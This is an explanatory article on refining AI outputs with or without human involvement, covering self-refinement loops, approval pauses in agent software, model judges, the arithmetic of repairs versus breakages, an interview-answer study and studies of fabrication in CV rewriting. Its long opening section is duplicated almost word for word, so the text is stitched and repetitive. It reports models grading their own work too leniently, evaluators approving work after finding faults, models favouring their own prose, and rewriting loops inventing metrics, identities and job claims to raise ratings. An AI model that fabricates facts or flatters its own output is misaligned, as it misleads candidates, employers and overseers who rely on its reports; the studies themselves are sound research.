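# Human-in-the-loop versus fully automated refinement of AI outputs

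## How a model's output is refined, and where a person can take part

Refinement means improving an AI model's existing output rather than producing a new one from scratch. The output might be an essay, a computer program, a medical opinion or a label on a piece of data. The model that produced it, another program, a person, or some mixture of these can make the changes. One pass of judging and revising an output is a round, which many papers call an iteration. An automated loop repeats these rounds without a person judging, informing or editing the output. In a human-in-the-loop process, a person supplies facts, criticism, edits or approval before the output is final.

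Automated refinement is appealing mostly because people are slow and expensive. But a model revising its own work can make it worse, with nobody there to notice.

### One draft through a round

Suppose a large language model (a program that generates text in response to a written prompt) has to email a colleague for some figures, and its first draft reads "Send me the data ASAP". *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses that line as an example of how people revise their own writing, and its method takes a model through the same steps. The draft is first judged unfit to send. Someone or something then has to find the fault, which here is the tone. The draft is revised to "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" A second judgement finds nothing rude in it, and the process stops.

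In *Self-Refine*, a single model writes the draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, using a different prompt for each step. The feedback prompt asks for comments that are specific (they point to a particular phrase or line) and actionable (they propose a change). One of the paper's examples is a small program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Useful feedback identifies the loop as the slow part and proposes using the formula N(N+1)/2 instead. A comment such as "Improve the efficiency" is neither specific nor actionable. Each revision prompt also includes all the earlier drafts and comments, so the model has a record of what has already gone wrong.

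A stopping rule determines when the rounds end. Madaan and colleagues stop after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a signal that the draft is good enough, and return the last draft. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) give every output a score between 0 and 1 and assign a monetary cost to each further round. The loop should continue only while the expected improvement is worth more than the next round costs. If a perfect score is worth a dollar and a round costs one cent, then with one round left, it is worth continuing only if the expected rise in the score is more than 0.01. With several rounds left, the calculation starts at the last round and works backwards, because paying for a round now also buys the chance to continue later.

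Another important difference from *Self-Refine* is that their loop keeps the best-scoring version so far, whichever round produced it. If the score is trustworthy, a bad revision does no harm beyond wasting a cent.

### Four places where a person can enter

The polite email may still be useless. Ashley may look after six datasets, and the email may not specify which one, or it may leave out a noon deadline. If the model can't access that information, rewording the email won't add it, and a person has to supply it.

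A person can also criticise the output and leave the rewriting to the model, for example by telling it that the email is too formal for a colleague at the next desk. This is guided refinement, in which the model revises after being told what is wrong. In self-refinement, the model has to find the faults itself. The two are easy to confuse, but a model that is good at one may be poor at the other.

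Or the person can edit the text directly. Or the person can change nothing and simply approve or reject it.

These four demand different things of people. A critic has to see the fault, while an editor also has to know how to fix it. Clicking to approve an output is quick, but reading it carefully enough to justify approval can take as long as criticising it.

Commercial software already offers much the same menu. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* is a documentation page for developers who build agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a database. When an agent proposes an action, the software can pause it and give a person up to four options:

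- approve the action as it stands;
- edit it before it runs;
- reject it, with feedback on why;
- respond, which means answering a question from the agent.

LangChain's software passes a "respond" message to the model as the successful result of an action, so LangChain warns developers not to use "respond" to refuse an action. When a reviewer edits an action, the software sends the model a note that the change was deliberate, with an instruction not to repeat the original action.

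Developers can also apply the pause only in some cases. In one of LangChain's examples, the agent reads a database freely, but any command that might change the data waits for a person. Deciding case by case whether a person or a machine handles an item is called routing. Routing is meant to send people the edge cases, the items on which the automated process is unusually likely to fail. That requires some way of recognising an edge case before the process fails.

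### Where the judgement comes from when no person gives it

An automated loop still needs a way to evaluate each draft. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) divides automated feedback into what the model gives itself and what comes from outside, such as from other models, software tools, reference sources and scoring formulas. For most purposes, it is enough to know whether the feedback comes from the same model, a second model or a mechanical check.

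The simplest arrangement is to have the same model evaluate its own output, but it may judge that output too favorably. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem was worst on matters of taste, such as web page design.

A second model, which may be the same software with different instructions, can grade the draft instead. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) recommends this arrangement when the criteria are clear, feedback demonstrably improves the output, and a model can give that feedback. The Anthropic engineer found that the separate evaluator was lenient too, and watched it identify real problems and then approve the work anyway. But making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the writing model critical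 of its own output.

A mechanical check runs the output or measures it. For the adding program, a test can input 10 and check that the result is 55. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such checks as fast, cheap, objective and repeatable. They also reject valid answers in an unexpected form, and they cover only what somebody thought to test, so a program that returned 55 for every input would pass the test above. No simple test can establish whether an email is rude, which is why loops for prose mostly use a model as the checker instead.

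A model judge is an AI model that evaluates outputs in place of a person. It may score an output, pick the better of two, rank several or write a critique. Anthropic notes that model judges can handle open-ended work, but that their judgments vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human judgments.

### When a round helps and when it does harm

Suppose that each output is either right or wrong, and that a share *a* of them is right to begin with. A round of refinement repairs a fraction *g* of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction *b* of the right ones. The share of right outputs then changes by

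(1 − a)g − ab

and the round helps only when (1 − a)g is greater than ab.

A refinement round can lower accuracy even when it repairs a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. For example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right (a = 0.80). The round repairs 20% of the wrong answers (g = 0.20) and spoils 6% of the right ones (b = 0.06). It therefore repairs 40 of the 200 wrong answers and spoils 48 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%.

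Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this formula is just arithmetic. It requires no assumptions about how models work and holds for any set of items that someone has judged before and after revision by the same rule, such as a reference answer, a set of software tests or a fixed constraint. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out the same formula and concludes that reporting only accuracy before and after is not enough. A net loss of eight answers could mean 40 repairs and 48 breakages, or no repairs and eight breakages, and those are very different problems to fix.

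Rearranged, the condition is that g must exceed b × a/(1 − a). The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 at 75% accuracy, 4 at 80% and, as Reitich calculates, 19 at 95%. So the better the first drafts, the harder it is for a round to raise accuracy. With 95% of outputs right and b still at 6%, even a round that repaired every wrong output would lower accuracy, since it would gain 5 percentage points and lose 5.7.

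If g and b stay the same each round, running more rounds brings accuracy to g/(g + b), wherever it started. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their paper builds on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which separated a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones. With the numbers above, accuracy settles at 0.20/0.26, or about 76.9%. The table shows three versions of the example.

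| Rounds completed | Start at 80%, b = 0.06 | Start at 50%, b = 0.06 | Start at 80%, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 79.2% | 57.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 62.2% | 87.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.0% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 97.9% |
| No limit | 76.9% | 76.9% | 100% |

The same procedure helps the weak starter but hurts the strong one. The last column shows the effect of a perfect check. If the loop never changes an answer that is already right, b is zero and accuracy cannot fall. I would not rely on the 100% figure, though.

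## How a model's output is refined, and where a person can take part

Refinement means changing an AI model's existing output to make it better. The output might be an essay, a computer program, a medical opinion or a label on a piece of data. The model that produced it, another program, a person, or some mixture of these can make the changes. A round, which many papers call an iteration, is one pass of judging an output and revising it. An automated loop repeats these rounds without a person judging, informing or editing the output. In a human-in-the-loop process, a person supplies facts, criticism, edits or approval before the output is final.

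Fully automated refinement is appealing mostly because people are slow and expensive. But a model revising its own work can also make it worse, and no person is checking the revisions to catch this.

### One draft through a round

A large language model (a program that generates text in response to a written prompt) might draft a work email asking a colleague for some figures as "Send me the data ASAP". *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses that line as an example of how people revise their own writing, and its method takes a model through the same steps. The draft is first judged unfit to send. A person or a program then identifies the fault, which here is the tone, and the draft is revised to "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" The new version is judged again, and the process stops because nothing in it is rude.

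In *Self-Refine*, a single model writes the draft, gives feedback and revises, using a different prompt for each step. The feedback is meant to be specific, pointing to a particular phrase or line, and actionable, proposing a change. One of the paper's examples is a small program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Useful feedback identifies the loop as the slow part and proposes the formula N(N+1)/2 instead, while "Improve the efficiency" does neither. Each revision prompt also includes all the earlier drafts and comments, so that the model has a record of past mistakes.

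The stopping rule is the condition that ends the rounds. Madaan and colleagues allow at most four rounds, or fewer if the feedback contains a signal that the draft is good enough, and they return the last draft. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) give every output a score between 0 and 1 and assume that every further round costs money. The loop should continue only while the expected improvement is worth more than the price of a round. Suppose a perfect score is worth a dollar and a round costs one cent. With one round left, the loop should continue only if the score is expected to rise by more than 0.01. With several rounds left, the calculation works backwards from the last one, because running a round now also keeps open the option of continuing later.

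Their loop also differs from *Self-Refine* by keeping the best-scoring version so far, whichever round produced it. If the score is trustworthy, a bad revision then wastes only a cent.

### Four places where a person can enter

The polite email may still be useless. Ashley may look after six datasets, and the draft may not say which one it means or that the deadline is noon. If the model can't access that information, rewording the draft won't supply it, and a person has to.

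A person can also tell the model that the email is too stiff for someone at the next desk and let it do the rewriting. This is guided refinement, in which the model revises after being told what is wrong. In self-refinement, the model has to find the faults itself. The two are easy to confuse, but a model that is good at one may be poor at the other.

Or the person can edit the text directly. Or the person can change nothing and simply approve or reject it.

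These four tasks demand different things of people. A critic has to see the fault, and an editor also has to know how to fix it. Approval can take as long as criticism if the person reads the output carefully enough for the approval to mean something, even though the click itself is quick.

Tools for software developers already offer much the same menu. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* is a documentation page for people who build agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a database. When an agent proposes an action, the software can pause it and give a person up to four options:

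- approve the action as it stands;
- edit it before it runs;
- reject it, with feedback on why;
- respond, which means answering a question from the agent.

LangChain's software passes a "respond" message to the model as the successful result of an action, so LangChain warns developers not to use it for refusals. After a reviewer edits an action, the model receives a note that the change was deliberate and an instruction not to repeat the original action.

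Developers can also limit the pause to some cases. In one of LangChain's examples, the agent reads a database freely, but any command that might change the data waits for a person. Deciding case by case whether a person or a machine handles an item is called routing. It is meant to send people the edge cases, the items on which the automated process is unusually likely to fail. This requires a way to recognise an edge case before the failure happens.

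### Where the judgement comes from when no person gives it

An automated loop still needs a way to evaluate each draft. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) divides automated feedback into feedback from the model itself and feedback from outside it, such as from other models, software tools, reference sources and scoring formulas. For most purposes, it is enough to know whether the same model, a second model or a mechanical check evaluates the draft.

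Having the same model evaluate its own output is the simplest arrangement, but the model may be too lenient. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that agents grading their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem was worst in matters of taste, such as web page design.

A second model can do the grading instead, and it may well be the same software running separately under different instructions. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) recommends this arrangement when the criteria are clear, feedback demonstrably improves the output, and a model can give that feedback. The Anthropic engineer found that even the separate evaluator was lenient, and watched it identify real problems and then approve the work anyway. But making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the writing model critical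 of its own output.

A mechanical check runs the output or measures it. For the adding program, a test can supply the number 10 and look for the answer 55. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such checks as fast, cheap, objective and repeatable. But they fail valid answers that arrive in an unexpected form, and they cover only what somebody thought to test. A program that returned 55 for every input would pass the test above. No simple test can establish whether an email is rude, so loops for prose mostly use a model to check the output instead.

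A model judge is an AI model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. Anthropic notes that such judges can evaluate open-ended work, but that their verdicts vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human judgments.

### When a round helps and when it does harm

Suppose that each output is either right or wrong, and that a share *a* of them is right to begin with. A round of refinement repairs a fraction *g* of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction *b* of the right ones. The share of right outputs then changes by

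(1 − a)g − ab

and the round helps only when (1 − a)g is greater than ab.

For example, if a model gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right, a = 0.80. The round repairs 20% of the wrong answers (g = 0.20) and spoils 6% of the right ones (b = 0.06). Accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2% even though the repair rate is higher, because 20% of the 200 wrong answers is 40, while 6% of the 800 right answers is 48.

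*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this formula is pure bookkeeping. It assumes nothing about how models work, and it holds for any set of items that someone has judged before and after refinement by the same rule, such as a reference answer, a set of software tests or a fixed constraint. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives the same formula and warns that the change in accuracy alone hides the risk. A net loss of eight answers could mean 40 repairs and 48 breakages, or no repairs and eight breakages, and those are very different processes to fix.

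Rearranging the condition gives g > b × a/(1 − a). The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 at 75% accuracy, 4 at 80% and, as Reitich calculates, 19 at 95%. So the more accurate the first drafts, the harder it is for a round to raise accuracy. With 95% of outputs right and b still at 6%, even a round that repaired every wrong output would lower accuracy, because it would gain 5 points and lose 5.7.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if g and b stay the same in every round, accuracy settles at g/(g + b), wherever it started. The paper builds on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which separated a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones. With the numbers above, accuracy settles at 0.20/0.26, or about 76.9%. The table shows three versions of the example, all with g = 0.20.

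| Rounds completed | Start at 80%, b = 0.06 | Start at 50%, b = 0.06 | Start at 80%, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 79.2% | 57.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 62.2% | 87.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.0% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 97.9% |
| No limit | 76.9% | 76.9% | 100% |

The same procedure helps the weak starter and hurts the strong one. The last column shows the effect of a perfect check: if the loop never spoils an answer that is already right, accuracy can only rise. The 100% figure is somewhat doubtful, though, because an average repair rate hides differences between items, and an item with no chance of repair stays wrong however long the loop runs.

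A person can change every term in this sum. Supplying missing facts and good criticism raises g, rejecting bad revisions lowers b, and choosing which outputs to revise changes a. Suppose someone picks out 200 doubtful answers from the 1,000, and half of them are right. At the same rates, revising only those answers repairs 20 and spoils 6, which raises the total to 814, compared with 792 after revising everything. Zhang calls an automatic version of this selector a gate. Any rule for when a person should step in has to account for these quantities and the person's time.

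### What to count

Accuracy is one measure of quality, but an essay or an email has to be judged by a score or a comparison between versions instead. Besides the quality of the final output, it is also worth recording the number of rounds, the minutes a person spent, what that person learned, and what data the process produced for a model to use.

The number of rounds is not a reliable measure of effort. The Anthropic engineer's web-page loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours, because the evaluator opened each page and clicked around in it before grading, but none of that needed a person. A single round in which someone has to find a forgotten fact might take half an hour of that person's time. The price per round also varies. Hammar and colleagues put it at a quarter of a cent for one commercial model and a full cent for another. More rounds don't guarantee a better result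 either, as the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

A loop that runs without people can still depend on hours of human judgement beforehand. The engineer had to read the evaluator's logs, find the verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades were useful. Whoever writes a set of software tests does similar work in advance.

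The last two measures are both called training value. One is what the person taking part learns from a round, and the other is what a model learns if someone later trains it on the result. A round can have a lot of one and none of the other. A student who reads a model's criticism of an essay may learn a lot without producing any data, while a worker who spends an afternoon clicking on the better of two answers produces plenty of data but may learn nothing.

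Those clicks are preference labels, which record which of two outputs is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains how developers use them to build a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs. Training pushes the preferred output's score above the rejected one's. The gap between two outputs' scores determines the predicted chance that a judge would prefer the first. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the first output leads by 2 points.

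AI models can also supply the labels. According to Lambert, model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones as examples for other models to imitate, but the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The resulting score at best approximates what people want, and training a model too hard to raise that score can move its outputs away from what people want.

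## Interview answers: one round with the candidate's help against five rounds without

In the earlier example, rewording could not establish which dataset Ashley should send, because only the message's sender knew. Behavioural interviews depend almost entirely on facts of that kind, because the employer asks candidates how they handled past situations, such as a missed deadline or a disagreement with a manager. A model can tidy up the story, but it has no access to what the candidate actually did.

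*Context Over Compute* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated loop with a human-in-the-loop process on 50 such questions and answers. It concluded that the candidate's help produced similar ratings with a fifth as many rounds, rescued more of the weak answers and left people more confident. Most of those claims are weaker than they look. Asking the candidate is still a good idea, but the best evidence for it comes from studies of automated CV rewriting.

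### The two procedures

Every answer went through both procedures. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model that was already dated by 2026, did the rewriting and the rating.

In the automated loop, the model rates the answer and writes feedback on its weaknesses. It then reasons through that feedback in writing (a technique called chain-of-thought prompting), produces a new version and rates it again. The loop ends when the answer earns the top rating, "Strong Hire", or after five rounds.

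The human-in-the-loop procedure starts from the same kind of feedback, but the model takes probing questions from it and asks the candidate. The candidate replies with real details, and the model works them into a new version of the answer, which it then rates.

The rating instructions are harsh in order to imitate a sceptical interviewer. The model must "assume no skill unless explicitly demonstrated", give credit only for actions that the candidate clearly drove, and question whether the example was big enough to count. It must also lower the rating by one level if the answer contains no metrics.

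The automated loop has a problem when an answer lacks a fact that only the candidate knows. Suppose the answer is "I made our software releases faster", with no figure. The model marks it down, and the rewriting step then tries to raise the rating. The loop can either leave the gap and accept the lower rating or invent a figure, such as "cut release time by 40%". A candidate who is asked for the figure may remember that a release used to take two hours and now takes 25 minutes, and perhaps also that a colleague wrote half the scripts.

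### The ratings came out about the same

Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments on the same 50 answers. The first measured how much the ratings improved under the procedures above. The second allowed up to ten rounds to see when the ratings stopped changing.

| Measure | Automated loop | With the candidate's help |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating gain, on a scale of 0 to 4 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Answers that improved | 19 | 18 |
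| Answers that stayed the same | 27 | 30 |
| Answers that got worse | 4 | 2 |
| Average rounds run, first experiment | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Average round at which the final rating appeared, second experiment | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Weak answers that reached "Hire", second experiment | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The two average gains differ by 0.06 rating points per answer, or three points in total across 50 answers. Chance could easily produce a gap this small if the procedures were equally good (p = 0.705), but the result doesn't prove that they are. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 points in favour of the automated loop to about 0.38 in favour of the candidate's help, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for either. Under both procedures, more than half of the answers didn't improve.

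A bigger worry is that no human interviewer checked these ratings, because models tend to prefer their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) gave models pairs of CV summaries describing the same person, one written by a human and one by the model judging them. After adjusting for measures of writing quality, they found that the larger models still favoured their own version by 67 to 82 percentage points. An 82-point gap means the model picks its own version about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%. Most models still preferred their own version when they had only polished the human's summary, which is close to refining an interview answer.

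So part of the gain of roughly 0.6 points may come from GPT-4o-mini's bias toward its own prose. The bias probably matters less for the comparison between the procedures, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the final text in both. Zhu and colleagues checked a small share of the answers with two other models but give no figures. They also acknowledge that they haven't tested their harsh rating instructions against real interviewers.

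### Five rounds against one

The claim of "5× fewer iterations" mostly describes the stopping rules. The human-in-the-loop procedure, as Zhu and colleagues set it out, asks its questions once and stops. The automated loop keeps going until it reaches "Strong Hire", and in the first experiment all 50 answers ran to the five-round limit. (Oddly, Zhu and colleagues list "Strong Hire" among the starting ratings of these answers, so the early stop may not have worked as they describe it.)

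The second experiment is a fairer test, because both procedures could run for up to ten rounds and stopped once the rating had stayed the same for three rounds in a row. An answer whose rating never changed counts as settling at round zero. The automated loop settled after 0.54 rounds on average and the human-in-the-loop procedure after 0.70, so the human-in-the-loop procedure's earlier advantage slightly reverses. Around half of the answers' ratings never changed, and most of the others reached their final value in the first round, so four of the automated loop's five rounds in the first experiment were mostly wasted.

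The four extra rounds were wasted, but they would cost only one to four cents in total at the prices Hammar and colleagues used. Zhu and colleagues don't report how long the candidates spent on their single round, so nobody can tell from these results whether the help was worth the time.

### The 25 weak answers

The candidate's help looks most useful for the half of the answers that started at "Leaning No Hire". All 25 eventually reached "Hire" with that help, compared with 21 (84%) in the automated loop. Answers that started at "Hire" stayed there under both procedures.

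The gap was small at first. The round-by-round figures imply that after one round, 18 of the 25 weak answers had reached "Hire" automatically and 20 had with the candidate's help. The candidate's help brought the figure to 100% only at round three, so the second experiment's perfect score does not show what a single round, as used in the first experiment, can achieve.

The final difference comes from four answers. If the procedures were equally good, each answer would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all four would favour the candidate's help with probability (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. Zhu and colleagues report that number as their p-value. The usual exact two-sided test also counts the chance of all four favouring the other procedure, which doubles the p-value to 0.125. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a less conservative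 version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and so gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. With only four answers, neither test can give a two-sided p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05, even when all four favour the same procedure.

Zhu and colleagues also call the effect large, citing a Cohen's h of 0.82. But h depends only on the two percentages, not on the number of answers, so it can't make up for the small sample. The result is in the direction one would expect if the four stubborn answers lacked facts rather than polish, and a larger study would be well worth running.

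### What the candidates gained

Participants' confidence rose from 3.16 to 4.16 on a five-point scale after they worked with the model, and the authenticity score rose from 2.94 to 4.53. Zhu and colleagues treat these changes as the main benefit of involving the candidate, but they report no such scores for the automated loop. Participants might also have felt more confident after just reading a polished version of their answer, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from answering the questions.

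The authenticity score has another problem. The procedure asks people to add their own details to an answer, so the answer is very likely to seem more authentic afterward. The original answers also came from publicly available sources, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain whether the participants had lived through the events in them. If they hadn't, the starting score could be low simply because people were rating a stranger's story.

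All 50 participants also completed a recall test, which Zhu and colleagues say shows that participants retained what they had learned. But the paper reports no scores, and completing the test doesn't show how much participants remembered. Similarly, feeling more confident doesn't mean they became more skilled.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes the sort of comparison group missing here, though for essays rather than interviews. In the study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4o-mini. People who had the model write much of the text rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs. Those who used it mainly for information or advice gave scores similar to the group without AI. This fits the idea that an answer feels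 more like the candidate's own when the candidate supplies the content. It isn't conclusive, because participants chose how heavily to use the model, and the heavy users may have differed from the start.

The heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote without AI. This suggests that candidates may not object when a model drifts from what they meant. They may well notice that the text doesn't sound like them and be happy with it anyway.

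### What a model does without the facts

Zhu and colleagues warn that an automated loop may generate "plausible but fabricated details", but they didn't count such details. In their study, answers written with the candidate's help contained an average of 4.34 personal details. CV rewriting offers better evidence about fabrication, because researchers can compare each claim in the new version with a known record.

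Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite ten synthetic CVs to suit different job advertisements, using an ordinary prompt that neither encouraged nor forbade invention. Of the 60 rewritten CVs, 58 (96.7%) contained at least one claim that the original didn't support, and the average was 6.8. The CVs had no names, for privacy, and in six cases the model made up an identity. In a smaller test, a newer model, Claude Fable 5, invented no identities but still added unsupported claims to 90% of the CVs.

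The model in the interview study has the same weakness. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, found an average of 5.36 errors per CV when GPT-4o-mini rewrote 25 synthetic CVs without safeguards, although they designed the job advertisements to provoke errors. Most of the errors involved cloud computing services that the original job description didn't mention. In one example, a role that used Amazon's data tools became one that used Microsoft's. They also describe a model adding a 90% reduction in response times to a job that had no performance figures. Their automatic checks didn't cover invented figures, which nobody can verify without the candidate's real work history.

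Telling the model not to make things up helps a lot. When Takano added strict factual rules to the prompt, unsupported claims fell by 86%, to 0.92 per CV, with almost no drawback, but half of the CVs still contained at least one. In an interview answer, even a model that follows the rule perfectly will have no figure for how much faster the releases became. The rule prevents a false answer but doesn't produce a better one, and the answer would still lose a level under the instructions that Zhu and colleagues used.

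Takano also tried letting the model write freely, then checked the CVs against a full list of each candidate's true claims. The check removed every invented identity. Each advertisement also contained a requirement that the candidate didn't meet, and the share of CVs that falsely claimed to meet it fell from 47% to 2%. But 75% of the CVs still had at least one unsupported claim, and 111 of the 244 brand-new claims survived. The surviving claims tended to be plausible, which makes them dangerous in an interview. Takano was the only reviewer, and another might do better or worse.

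If the candidate is asked for facts first, the model has less need to invent them than if the candidate only checks the answer afterwards. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly, and a model can also embellish real details. It is probably sensible to ask the candidate for the facts, tell the model not to add any, and then have the candidate read the result.

It is less clear that every extra round makes the invention worse. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase their own output up to five times and measured whether the text became more certain than the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 overstated the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the overstatement appeared in the first round. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a similar build-up of small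 factual changes over repeated processing. Tighter prompts and less random word choice reduced it.

Neither of those studies tested interview answers, but "I helped with the release" could turn into "I led the release" in much the same way, particularly when the rating instructions give credit only for what the candidate clearly drove. An extra round might do no harm, but it can't reveal what the candidate did. That is still a reason to ask the candidate, despite the problems with the numbers.

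This also affects the answers' value as training data. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a model on the finished answers, so they didn't measure how much that would help. But a developer who trained a model on the highest-rated answers from the automated loop could teach it to invent metrics. Answers containing the candidate's real details would be safer, if the candidate had agreed to share them.

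### How much the candidate has to say

Zhu and colleagues note that their procedure depends on the quality of the candidate's replies. A candidate can take part without adding anything, for example by answering "it went well."

Hwang, Ilyasa and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Twins*, studied something similar with 40 students in Indonesia. Gemini 2.5 Pro used each student's journal to build a profile of their habits, reasoning and values. Each student then answered 18 questions about their profile, and the model revised it. Profiles tended to improve more when students wrote longer replies. The correlation between word count and improvement was 0.54 for the students' own ratings of the profile and 0.49 for an automatic score of how well it matched facts from the journals.

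The replies varied a lot in how much usable detail they contained. When the model asked one student what exactly they did during their Wednesday badminton sessions, the student replied, "Play badminton with friends," which gave the model nothing to write down. Another reply described project meetings in which the group spends the first hour going over the requirements, then brainstorms, and finally assigns roles according to each person's strengths.

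Most students wrote short replies, and the average benefit was tiny. The automatic score rose from 74.57% to 75.48%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.135). The correlations don't prove that longer replies caused the larger gains. The students who wrote the most may have been more motivated, or more comfortable writing in English, which was a foreign language for all of them, so pressing a reluctant student for another 50 words might achieve nothing.

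The topic of the model's questions may matter too. Scores for habits and routines rose by about two points after the students' corrections, while those for reasoning and values barely changed, though none of these changes was statistically significant. One student said of the more abstract statements, "I kept thinking, 'Maybe this is partly true,'" and didn't know what to change. An interview candidate would probably have the same trouble with "How did you show ownership?" It is much easier to answer "How long did a release take before you changed the process, and how long did it take afterwards?"

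## Essays, law and mathematics problems: what models fix alone and what they fix when told

A model can't improve an interview answer if it doesn't know what the candidate did. Exam questions don't have this problem, because a good answer needs only the question and general knowledge. If a model still can't improve its answer, it is failing either to find the faults or to fix them. The best available test suggests that the main problem is finding them, since models repair most faults that someone points out but rarely notice the same faults alone.

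### Two early results that disagreed

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested their self-refinement loop on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but the gains varied widely by task. When GPT-4 refined its replies in a conversation, judges preferred the new version to the original 74.6% of the time. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the mathematics problems, so it had nothing to fix. The mathematics gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

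Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that self-refinement usually lowered accuracy on reasoning problems. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics after two rounds, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense after one. But when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the same test. In the earlier formula, using the answer key this way set *b* to zero. It also gave the model a strong hint, since being told to try again on a multiple-choice question rules out one option.

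Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of the original successes, the task of writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts. Refinement had raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. With a clearer first prompt, the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and refinement lowered that to 75.1%. So at least part of the original gain came from instructions that the first prompt should have contained.

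### A test with a checklist for every problem

Most of that early work used short answers that are easy to mark. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also includes long written answers. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains, including mathematics (32%), the humanities and social sciences (19%), and law (14%). The sources include essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam.

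Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions on what a good answer should contain. Some checklists came from the exam bodies, but for most problems AI models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers revised it by hand. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 checklist items and considered 96.1% of them appropriate. This suggests the items are sound, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, applied them correctly.

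The researchers tested 34 models. Each gave a first answer and could then revise it up to four times. In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and decided when to stop. In guided refinement, it was told after each version which checklist items it had failed. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item.

| Model | First answers that passed | After revising alone | After guided revision |
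|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.4% | 10.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Self-refinement lowered the pass rate of 20 of the 34 models, and the largest gain was 2.6 points. Guidance greatly improved the results of almost all the models, although the smallest still failed most problems.

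A good first answer didn't guarantee a good response to criticism. GPT-5 initially scored well above Claude Sonnet 3.7, but scored 14 points below it after both received guidance.

### Knowing what counts as a fault

Lee and colleagues ran an extra test that helps explain the gap. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist but didn't tell it which items its answer had failed. Its pass rate rose to 75.8%, or about 758 of 1,000 problems, compared with about 313 when it revised alone and 947 when it was also told which items it had failed.

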